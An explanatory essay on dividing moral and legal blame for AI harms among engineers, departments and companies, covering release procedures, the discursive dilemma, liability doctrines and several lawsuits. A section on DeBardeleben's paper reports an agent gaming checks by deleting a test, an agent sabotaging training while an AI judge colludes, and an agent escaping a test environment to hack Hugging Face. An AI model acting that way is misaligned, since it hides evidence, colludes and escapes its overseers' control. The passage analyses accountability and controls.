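Blame should not be divided among the people who share it, because each person's portion would shrink as more people took part. Suppose each of the four teams has ten members, so that each person gets 2.5 per cent. If a fifth team of ten makes a similar change, each person's share falls to 2 per cent, although none of the original 40 has behaved any better. A company could make everybody's blame negligible by hiring enough people. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that moral responsibility does not come in shares of a fixed sum. Braham and van Hees likewise don't calculate shares, and conclude only that a person bears some responsibility.

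It seems fairer to blame each person for their own fault, however many colleagues were also at fault. Someone responsible for a small lapse then deserves only a little blame, even if the harm was enormous. Thompson accepts this, along with the awkward result that the blame individuals deserve may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. It would be unfair to spread the rest among whoever is available, and better to ask whether the company itself deserves it.

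Junior staff usually deserve less blame than their managers, because they know less about the whole project and have worse alternatives. Braham and van Hees would not blame a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint for the bank robbery the thief then commits with it. They also would not expect a farmer to keep every cow off an overgrazed pasture if the family would starve. Losing a job is rarely that bad, but it can come close. An engineer whose right to live in the country depends on the job has much more to lose by refusing an order than a vice president with savings.

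This does not excuse junior staff from everything. Thompson observes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. An engineer may lose their job for refusing to make a change, but asking whether anyone has assessed the combined effect of the changes normally carries very little risk. So it can be fair to blame a junior engineer for not asking, even if it would be unfair to blame them for not refusing.

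A company's software records usually show which engineer made a change but may not show who set the deadline that left no time to test it. Investigators who rely on those records will find junior staff first. This can be unfair because, as Thompson notes, people who directly cause a harm are sometimes less culpable than others higher up.

### Speaking up and resigning

Someone who doubts that a model is safe can resign, refuse to contribute, or warn others. Resigning after changing the model does not undo the change. In the four-team example, the score stays at 8 and the company loses someone who might have objected. Resigning beforehand avoids contributing, but a replacement may make the same change.

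People who could be replaced often justify staying by saying that someone else would do the same work. Fastow conceded that this was no excuse for what he did at Enron. Thompson explains that if it excused one person, it would also excuse their replacement, and eventually everyone. Björnsson gives the example of an engineer who designs part of a land mine when many other engineers would have taken the job. Building the mine required someone willing to ignore what it would do, and this engineer was willing, so others may fittingly blame the engineer for the people it kills.

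The reasons for warning people can differ from the reasons for refusing to contribute. Suppose team A has discovered what all the teams' contributions add up to, and a warning from A would have an even chance of persuading two other teams to withdraw.

| What team A does | Chance of harm | Chance that A contributes to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its change and says nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Withdraws its change and says nothing | 100% | 0% |
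| Keeps its change and warns the others | 50% | 50% |
| Withdraws its change and warns the others | 50% or less | 0% |

Braham and van Hees's condition favours withdrawing silently over keeping the change and giving a warning, because it concerns only the chance that A contributes. Duijf (2023), in *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility*, compares seven possible criteria for blame without choosing between them. One of them depends on whether the person could have made the harm itself less likely, and it favours the warning. That criterion suits a company better, since a team that withdraws silently does nothing for the people the model will harm. The best choice is to withdraw and give a warning, which satisfies both.

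Many employees can't withdraw anything and can only object. On Björnsson's account, objecting matters because blame is a response to a failure to care, and an objection is evidence of caring. For this reason, Ravi Sinha's written objection at Meta to romantic AI characters under 18 counts in Sinha's favour, whatever happened afterwards.

How much a person needs to object depends on the danger and on who hears the objection. One message to colleagues may be enough for a minor fault in a chatbot's tone, but not for a fault that could kill someone, especially if those colleagues can't stop the release. An executive who can stop it and has been warned can no longer plead ignorance of the danger.

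## Can the company itself be blamed, apart from its staff?

Even when every employee is judged fairly, their combined blame can be less than the harm seems to deserve. Pettit, who devised the example of the three workers and the safety device, thought the organization itself sometimes deserves the rest. One of his examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operator, Townsend Thoresen, was extremely sloppy about safety, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the deaths.

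In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List largely agrees with Pettit, a frequent co-author, but warns against blaming a company just because it would be convenient when no person deserves the blame. If an unforeseeable stampede injures people in a town centre and nobody did anything wrong, then nobody is to blame, and it would be silly to blame "the crowd" instead. Anyone who wants to blame a company therefore has to explain how it differs from a crowd.

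### Companies as agents

In a 1979 article, the philosopher Peter French made the best-known early attempt to show that a company itself can be blamed (discussed in Hasnas 2012). French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart and rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's own. When staff decide something through this structure, they act for the company, which then has its own reasons for the act, "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief". An engineer who insults a customer acts personally, but a merger that the board approves under its own rules is the company's act.

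On French's view, Meta's chatbot standards look like the company's own policy, because several departments approved them. Meta later called the passages about children inconsistent with its policies. Both may be true, since a company can approve contradictory texts through the same structure. It is then hard to say what the company believed.

French also claimed that corporations are "full-fledged moral persons", with the rights and privileges that moral persons usually have. Many people who would blame an oil company would not want to give it a person's rights.

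List and Pettit require less of a group agent, which they define as an organized group that acts on beliefs and goals of its own. List notes that even a thermostat counts as an agent in this sense, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off. So a company can fairly easily be an agent, and the harder question is whether anyone can fittingly blame it.

Pettit set out conditions under which a group is fit to be held responsible, and List restates them. The group must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on those judgements. It must also have the information it needs, or reasonable access to it, and enough control to choose differently. These are roughly the conditions for blaming a person, and they don't include having feelings.

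OpenAI seems to have met all of these conditions when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. The company could judge the model against its Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. Its staff knew that the March version was also too flattering, and they could have restored an older one. A stampeding crowd has no comparable standard and no way to reconsider what it is doing.

### Three units and one release

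A group's decision can also differ from what most of its members think it should do. Suppose a company's rule is to release a model only if staff have tested it adequately and the remaining risk is acceptable. Three units each judge whether both conditions are met.

| | Adequate tests? | Acceptable remaining risk? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | No | No |
| Product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
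| Policy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Research thinks the tests were thorough but revealed too much danger. Policy can tolerate the dangers the tests revealed but thinks the testers missed others. The third unit thinks the tests were thorough and can tolerate the dangers. If the company asks each unit whether to release the model, two of the three say no. If it instead holds one majority vote on whether the tests were thorough and another on whether the dangers they revealed are tolerable, both pass by two to one, and the company releases the model even though two units oppose it.

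Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described it in 1986, using the example of three judges who must decide whether someone broke a contract. In *Judgment aggregation*, List (2012) calls voting on the separate questions the premise-based procedure and voting on the final question the conclusion-based procedure. Pettit's three workers used the premise-based procedure.

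With three units and two questions, the dilemma arises only when one unit says yes to both and the other two object to different things. If Research and Policy had both doubted the tests, a majority would have rejected the tests and the company would not have launched. The company therefore overrules its objectors because they disagree about what is wrong, and that disagreement is a poor reason to feel reassured about the launch.

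A longer checklist makes this worse. If five units answer five questions and each unit objects to a different one, every question passes by four votes to one, though all five units oppose the release. Requiring an 80 per cent majority on each question would not help, because each gets exactly 80 per cent.

An AI company would probably have each unit sign off on its own speciality rather than take votes like these. Research would vouch for the tests and Policy for the remaining risk. In this example both would honestly sign, and the company would launch although both think it shouldn't. An outsider reading the file would find two truthful approvals and no objection, because neither unit was asked whether to release the model.

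It may be reasonable for a company to rely on specialists in this way. Research probably knows more about testing than Policy does, so its confidence in the tests may deserve more weight than Policy's doubts, and Policy may be the better judge of acceptable risk. If so, the launch could be the right decision. But whoever approves it should at least know that two of the three units oppose it.

### Why no voting rule removes the problem

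Choosing a different voting rule won't solve this in general. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet four reasonable-sounding requirements at once. The rule must accept any consistent set of answers from each unit and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers for the company. It must also settle each question by the same method, using only the answers to that question, and give every unit equal weight.

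The release example shows why. If every unit counts equally and the method is the same for each question, whether the company accepts a statement can depend only on how many units accept it. Two units accept "the tests are adequate", two accept "the risk is acceptable", and two accept "we should not release the model". The company must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three.

If the company accepts all three judgments, it believes that both conditions for release are met but that it should not release the model, which contradicts its own rule. If it rejects all three, it believes that the tests are inadequate, the risk is unacceptable and it should release the model anyway, which is worse.

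So the company has to give up one of the requirements. It could vote only on the release and accept that it has no agreed reasons for the result, which would be awkward if a regulator asked for them. It could let one executive decide everything, which gives consistent answers but reduces the departments to advisers. Or it could keep the premise-based procedure and accept that it will sometimes launch a model that most units oppose. Each choice has a drawback, so a company that picks the third is not necessarily careless, though it would be careless to do so without noticing.

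### Blame for the decision and blame for the procedure

If the company releases the model and it harms people, Research and Policy can both show that they opposed the release, and Product can say that it answered both questions honestly. On List's account, the release is still the company's own action. The company can be at fault because two units had warned it and it could have waited.

The company can also be at fault for its procedure. This is easier to prove than fault for the decision, because a critic doesn't have to show that Research was right about the risk or that Policy was right about the tests. It is enough to show that the company had no way to learn that two of its three units opposed the launch. That would be a fault even if the model turned out to be harmless.

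*Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, a paper in moral philosophy, treats a group's ability to decide things that none of its members decided as strong evidence that the group is an agent in its own right, but the evidence seems weaker than that. Nobody would blame a spreadsheet that added up the three units' answers, even though it would also approve the release against the judgement of most of them.

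A company differs from a spreadsheet if it can notice the conflict and respond to it. Suppose a release committee reads the comments, sees that two units are opposed, and sends the model back for more tests. A company that regularly does this can act on judgements about right and wrong, as Pettit's conditions require. But a company too chaotic to notice conflicts may not meet the conditions, so the worst-run companies, possibly including Townsend Thoresen, would be the hardest to blame.

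List suggests that powerful organizations in risky fields should have to prove that they meet the conditions for being held responsible before they get a licence to operate. Under that rule, a hopelessly disorganized company could not run ferries. List and Pettit have also defended blaming groups that do not yet fully meet the conditions, because blame may push them to develop the procedures they lack, much as parents hold teenagers responsible for things they are only learning to control. The chance of improvement is a good reason to criticize a company, but it doesn't prove that the company already deserves the criticism.

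### Do only people have intentions?

Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business, has argued since the 1980s against the idea that companies can be morally responsible. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does, and that companies only have "as if" intentions. We may say that a company wants more users, much as we say that a plant wants water, but no single thing in the company has that desire.

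Velasquez also thinks that the main argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. Four people may together carry a piano that none of them could carry alone, but it doesn't follow that a fifth thing, "the group", carried it. Similarly, no one unit decided to release the model, but the three units and whoever wrote the voting rule may together account for the whole decision.

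List replies that actions can depend on people without being those people's actions. A person's movements depend entirely on the brain and muscles, but when someone robs a bank, we say the person did it, not the cerebellum. The reply is less convincing than it looks because a manager, unlike a cerebellum, can be blamed. List argues, however, that the point would hold even if another agent did the cerebellum's job.

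The release example provides a better reply. The same three units give the same honest answers, yet the company launches under one procedure and waits under the other. A full account of the decision must therefore include the procedure as well as the people. Velasquez could answer that someone chose the procedure, and often that will be true. But a sign-off process can also grow over years as different managers add forms, without anyone choosing it as a whole.

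Pettit answers the point about causes with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule strikes the glass hard enough to crack it, but if that molecule had missed, another would have done it, because the water was boiling. Similarly, an engineer releases the new model to the public, but if that engineer had refused, a colleague would probably have done it, because the company had approved the launch. The engineer's action and the company's approval both explain the release, so the company's responsibility doesn't cancel the engineer's.

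List also argues that economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, and that we should usually believe in whatever our best explanations require. Velasquez's "as if" reading is a reasonable answer, because treating a company as if it wanted profit may predict its behaviour very well whether or not it really wants anything.

List accepts part of the objection about guilt, that companies almost certainly have no feelings. He concludes that they have no rights of their own, only those that are useful for society to give them. We can then blame a company without owing it a person's rights, which removes the strangest part of French's theory. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that a company can have something that works like guilt but isn't felt, such as a recognized duty to make amends that changes what it does next.

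How much this matters depends on what people want from blame. A company cannot suffer, so blaming it will never satisfy someone who wants the wrongdoer to suffer. It can still explain what happened, apologize and change its conduct, though its apology may be sincere only in the sense that the company acts on it. Victims' families probably want both the suffering and these responses, which may be why a letter signed by a chief executive means more to them than an unsigned post.

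### Who pays when people blame a company?

Even if a company can deserve blame, punishing it may be unfair to others. A fine reduces the value of the shares, and a company short of money may dismiss staff. The researchers who opposed the release could lose their jobs as easily as the product managers who wanted it. Hasnas judges corporate moral responsibility by its practical consequences and concludes that the idea is ethically acceptable only when it has no practical significance.

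Punishing a company probably isn't unfair just because it also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Imprisoning a parent hurts their children, and few people think this makes all punishment unfair. Shareholders would have gained from a successful launch, so they have less reason to complain about sharing the cost of a harmful one. That argument doesn't work for a junior employee without shares, or for someone who holds shares only through a pension fund.

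Hasnas's objection also has more force against some forms of blame than others. Besides fines, List mentions restrictions on what a company may do. Compared with a fine, an order to stop offering a chatbot to teenagers until it passes certain tests would affect the product that caused the harm more and the staff as a whole less, although it would still cost the company money. Criticism that leads a company to change its release procedure may do very little harm to innocent people.

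Another worry is that blaming the company shelters its executives. Velasquez cites press coverage of National Semiconductor, a chip maker that pleaded guilty in 1984 to a scheme involving faked tests. One headline reported that two workers had tried to stop the cheating. A guilty plea in the company's name doesn't distinguish those two from the people who faked the tests or the managers who allowed it. Similarly, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update uses "we" for both whoever approved the launch and the testers who had doubts.

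Pettit replies that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have a reason to organize their work so that the group did harm while each of them had an excuse. Blaming the company weakens that incentive, because its members then have something to lose from a badly designed organization.

List adds that individuals are also to blame if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the decision as managers or officials, authorized it as directors or owners, or designed the organization. In the release example, these could be the product head who launched the model, the board members who approved the process, and whoever wrote a form with no question about the release itself. List doesn't expect their blame to add up to the company's, and since blame is not a fixed sum, blaming the company doesn't reduce theirs.

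It therefore seems right to blame the company for a faulty procedure, especially if the people who set it up have left, and to blame individuals for what they knew and concealed or ignored. In practice, blaming one can make it harder to blame the other. A company that has apologized and paid may find it easier to resist questions about its executives, and a company that has dismissed an engineer may claim to have fixed the problem.

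### Blame that arrives too late

Blaming a company after a harm does little for the victims unless the prospect of blame made someone more careful beforehand. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that this prospect encourages less care when companies hand decisions to AI agents. A human operator considering a risky shortcut knows it could end their career, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Its operators can retrain it or shut it down, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of its mistake. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

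One of the paper's examples is an agent that must rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent might get the program to finish by loosening the limits on numerical error or by deleting the check that revealed the problem, but either would hide evidence that the scientists need. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk punishment, and that risk could deter them beforehand. If the agent does it, the laboratory may suffer later, but that threat does not affect the agent's choice.

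DeBardeleben accepts the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable, and that regulators can instead pursue the company that makes or uses it. Liability gives companies a reason to take care, but unless they respond by putting controls in place before an agent acts, liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

DeBardeleben recommends mostly ordinary engineering controls. Operators should give an agent only the permissions its task needs, require separate approval for sensitive actions, keep records that nobody can alter, and make changes easy to reverse. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. A second AI model is not automatically an independent check. In Anthropic's simulations, one agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

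The paper's main real case is the July 2026 intrusion, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, none of which a person had directed individually. But people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse such requests, and had relied on a barrier that failed. DeBardeleben therefore thinks it misleading to say that the model "went rogue". The company decided how much the agent could do, so accountability belongs with the company.

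DeBardeleben argues from analysis and examples, and doesn't measure how much these controls reduce harm. The argument may also exaggerate the contrast with people. Fear of punishment often fails to deter employees, and a company that expects a lawsuit may install controls without anyone telling it to. Still, the timing problem also applies to human departments. A fine may come years after a launch, when the manager who pushed for the launch has collected a bonus and left.

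In the release example, the company could act on its responsibility beforehand by adding a question to the form that asks each unit whether it would release the model. If most said no, somebody would have to explain in writing why the launch should go ahead. A determined executive could still launch the model, but could no longer say that every unit had approved.

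## Whom does the law hold to account?

People harmed by an AI model can usually sue the company that made it without knowing which department was at fault. Civil courts generally treat an employee's carelessness as the employer's, and they can also ask simply whether the product was safe. Large companies have been harder to convict of crimes, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and prosecutors traditionally had to find it in one very senior person. Engineers and executives can be personally liable too, but people suing AI companies seldom know enough about the company's inner workings to name anyone below the chief executive.

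### Suing the company without finding the department

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Suppose a tester sees a chatbot tell users to double a dose of medicine and doesn't report it. If the tester's silence was negligent, the company owes the injured user compensation, whatever its rules required of testers.

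The victim doesn't always have to identify the careless employee. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), an English patient had an operation on two stiff fingers and left hospital with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. He couldn't show whether the surgeon, another doctor or a nurse had made the mistake. The Court of Appeal held the hospital authority liable because it employed all of them and could not explain how the injury could have happened without negligence.

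Vicarious liability still requires at least one employee who did something wrong. In the example of the four teams, whose small changes together made a model dangerous, perhaps no employee did. The victim can then argue that the company itself was negligent because it gave nobody the job of checking the combined effect of the changes. Evidence that every team did its part does not rebut this claim and may even support it.

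Product liability law avoids most questions about what staff did. In most American states, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks a warning. Someone harmed by a flattering chatbot could argue that a less flattering version was practical, without showing whether research or product staff chose the flattering one. But many courts ask whether a safer design was reasonable, and the evidence on that can closely resemble evidence of negligence.

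American courts developed product liability law for physical goods, so AI companies can argue that a chatbot is a service, or that its answers are speech. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 but Congress has not passed, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers under federal law.

### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 law, covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier stay under the old rules, though a company that substantially modifies one may bring it under the new ones. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

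A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. They could not claim for money lost through a chatbot's bad tax advice. A company could not claim after an AI agent broke into its computers, because the directive protects only individuals.

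The rules on evidence matter most for a company with many departments. Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can still try to disprove the defect or the link. So a user who suffered a delusional crisis would not have to prove how a reward signal changed the model.

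Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product left their control. The directive removes this defence for software updates that the manufacturer controls, which would have been important in a case about the GPT-4o update. A company can also argue that the defect was undiscoverable given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has abolished that defence. Because the standard is what anyone could have known, a company can't use this defence just because one department hadn't read another's research. OpenAI would have found it difficult to use for sycophancy, since Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022.

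If several businesses contributed to a defective product, such as the developer of a model and the maker of the app that uses it, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The businesses must then divide the cost among themselves. If a single company made the product, the victim's claim is against that company, not its employees.

### Why criminal courts look for a guilty person

English courts convict companies quite often. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, counted more than 5,000 convictions of corporations and other bodies in 2020. Many offences, including some on food and workplace safety, require no guilty state of mind. Fraud does, and because a company has no mind of its own, a court must decide whose state of mind counts as the company's.

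The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price and ran out of the reduced packets. An assistant put full-price packets on the shelf, and the store manager failed to check. The law gave Tesco a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken reasonable care. The House of Lords decided that the store manager was another person, because only people who controlled the company, such as its directors, counted as its "directing mind and will". Tesco was cleared, partly because it had set up a chain of supervision to prevent such mistakes.

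Some politicians objected immediately. In Parliament, the minister told Mr Fletcher-Cooke, an MP, that he thought the decision had not significantly affected the protection that the Act gave. Fletcher-Cooke complained that nobody had expected a large firm to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971).

The rule favours large companies because their directors are further from the work. *Summary Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper*, the Law Commission's summary of its 2022 proposals, reports the criticism that it is easier to convict small businesses than complex organizations. It also describes rulings in the prosecution of the bank Barclays that even a managing director and a finance director acting together might not be the company's directing mind if they lacked authority for the conduct in question. By that standard, perhaps only the full board of a large AI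 company would count as its directing mind.

English judges also refused to combine several people's faults. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, the manslaughter prosecution of its operator collapsed in 1990 because no directing mind was individually guilty. In 2007 Parliament created the offence of corporate manslaughter, which applies if a company's gross breach of duty causes a death and the way senior management organized the company's activities was a substantial element in that breach. A court can therefore consider the arrangement as a whole. This offence fits harm that arises between departments better than any other in English law, but it covers only deaths.

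### Britain's senior manager rule

In December 2023, Britain relaxed the general test for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company now commits the crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended this rule to all offences from 29 June 2026. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) explain that the old directing-mind rule still applies alongside it.

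A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organization, or in deciding how to run it. Job titles and formal reporting lines don't determine who qualifies, according to *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The test therefore suits a matrix organization, where an executive on either the specialist line or the product line can qualify. The head of all research at an AI company probably would, but the head of a 14-person group such as OpenAI's Model Behavior team probably would not, however much that group knew.

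Under this rule, companies cannot defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable precautions, as they can under Britain's separate offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the odd example of a manager who steals from the company, which could then be guilty of a fraud committed against it. Prosecutors can decline to bring such a case if it is not in the public interest. They have been very cautious, and by July 2026 they had brought no case under the 2023 version of the rule.

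The 2026 Act makes it easier to convict a company for what one senior manager did, but it does little about harm that arises when several people each know only some of the relevant facts. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out that prosecutors must prove the underlying offence against the senior manager, including any intent, knowledge or recklessness it requires. Suppose it were a crime to release a chatbot knowing that it gives children dangerous advice. The head of research knows about the advice, the head of product knows that children use the chatbot, and the head of operations approves the release knowing neither fact. All three are senior managers, but none has committed the crime, so the company hasn't either.

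### Adding up what employees know

American federal law starts from a wider rule, under which a company is guilty of any crime an employee commits within the scope of their job, if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. The Law Commission rejected a similar rule for offences that require fault, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Law Commission and corporate crime*. But even the American rule requires one employee to have committed the whole crime.

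A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), upholding a conviction based on the combined knowledge of a bank's employees. American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than the limit, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The jury convicted. The appeals court agreed with the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge, so the pieces together make up what the company knows.

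Under this doctrine of collective knowledge, the company in the chatbot example would count as knowing that its product gave children dangerous advice, even though none of its staff knew it. That seems right if the company arranged its departments so that no one put the facts together. Without a rule like this, a company could protect itself by keeping its departments ignorant of each other's work.

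Critics doubt that the case supports so broad a rule. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that lawyers had built a mythology around it. The appeals court also relied on evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties, so the conviction did not rest only on adding together pieces of knowledge held by innocent employees. Courts have since been more sceptical. An appeals court refused to let collective knowledge prove that a contractor had knowingly deceived the government in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, a 2010 case about false claims for government money.

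The doctrine can also be unfair. An employee who makes a false statement believing it is true is not lying, and neither is a colleague who knows the truth but has never heard the statement. By combining the statement with the colleague's knowledge, the law treats the company as having lied although no one in it did. This looks more like negligence, and punishing it as fraud exaggerates the wrong. The doctrine is easier to justify for a duty such as reporting cash, which the bank could meet only by bringing the information together.

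| Rule | Whose crime counts as the company's? | Can prosecutors combine what several people knew? |
|---|---|---|
| British directing-mind rule | Someone in control of the company, usually a director | No |
| British senior manager rule | Someone who helps run a substantial part of the company | No, one manager must commit the whole offence |
| Ordinary American federal rule | Any employee doing their job partly for the company's benefit | No |
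| American collective knowledge doctrine | The company's own, using the facts its employees knew | Yes, though courts dispute how far this goes |

### When an engineer or executive is personally liable

An employee who negligently injures someone is usually liable alongside the employer. Victims seldom sue employees, because the company has more money. In California, employers must generally cover the losses employees incur in doing their jobs, so an engineer who lost such a case might not pay in the end.

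To hold an executive personally liable, the victim must usually show direct participation, meaning that the executive took part in the wrongful conduct, ordered it or approved it. Holding the office is not enough. A chief executive who overruled a safety team and insisted on a launch could be liable on this basis, but one who never heard of the dispute probably would not be. The rule is fair to people who had nothing to do with a harm, but it rewards executives for staying out of difficult decisions.

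American food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had found rats in its warehouses, and Park had delegated the problem to people he considered dependable. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had failed to do so. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent, but Park could have avoided conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

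Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Park paid only $250 in fines, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had made people ill with salmonella. Under the doctrine, executives can't escape liability by choosing not to know about violations. It is also harsh, since an executive can go to prison for a subordinate's failure, and courts have mostly limited it to laws on matters such as food, drugs and pollution. It could apply to an executive whose company sells AI software as a medical device, but not to one in charge of an ordinary chatbot, because no comparable federal law covers chatbots.

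### Whom the AI lawsuits name

People suing AI companies rely mainly on civil law. Four cases show how their choice of defendant depends on their legal theory and on what they can find out.

| Case | Defendants | Main theories | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) | The company, its two founders, Google | Defective product, negligence, deceptive practices | Agreement to settle in January 2026 |
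| *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) | OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, unnamed employees and investors | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 |
| British Columbia's suit (September 2026) | OpenAI, Altman | Failure to alert the police | OpenAI says the case had not met its threshold for a report |
| California's suit (November 2026) | Two OpenAI organizations, "DOES 1-100" | Unfair competition, public nuisance | OpenAI objects that California has singled it out |

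Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. She also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked before and after running the company. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. She allowed most of the claims to continue and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the founders were personally liable.

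Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. They accuse Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, of rushing GPT-4o to market in 2024 and bypassing safety tests. They also sued ten "John Doe" employees, meaning executives, managers and engineers they could not yet identify who had allegedly taken part in that decision, and ten unnamed investors who had allegedly pressed for it. To hold individuals liable for direct participation, the Raines must identify them, but they can pursue their product claims against the company without those names.

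OpenAI replied that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many similar suits in California's courts now belong to a single coordinated proceeding. This lets judges deal with shared questions together, including whether ChatGPT is a product. Four more suits arrived in October 2026.

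The Tumbler Ridge cases concern what OpenAI failed to do after its staff flagged the killer's account. American law rarely holds anyone liable for not preventing another person's crime, unless they had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. California's courts found such a relationship between therapists and their patients in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Courts have not settled whether a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's investigators had read the conversations and some had wanted to call the police, but the company could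 still argue that it had no duty to warn.

British Columbia is suing in federal court in San Francisco for the costs of the attack, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Citing whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, the province says that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian.

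The uncertainty over who decided not to alert the police therefore matters much more to Altman than to OpenAI. If the company had a duty to warn, it broke that duty whether the decision came from Altman, another executive or the reviewers. Altman's personal liability probably depends on evidence that he took part in the decision. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, and British Columbia's suit is at an early stage.

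### California and its hundred unnamed defendants

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), he blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "DOES 1-100", with no executive or department named.

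The DOES are placeholders. Under California law, a plaintiff who doesn't know a defendant's name can use an invented one and replace it when they learn the real name. If they follow the rules, a court can treat the new defendant as part of the case from the start, even if the deadline for suing has since passed. Lawyers often choose a generous round number of Does, so the hundred here isn't a count of people Bonta believes are guilty. A Doe may also turn out to be a company. The complaint uses "OpenAI" to mean the two organizations and the Does together, so an executive could be added later, though the complaint doesn't indicate that one will be.

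Bonta has two legal theories. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He also calls its conduct a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither theory requires him to show which team left the testing environment insecure. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

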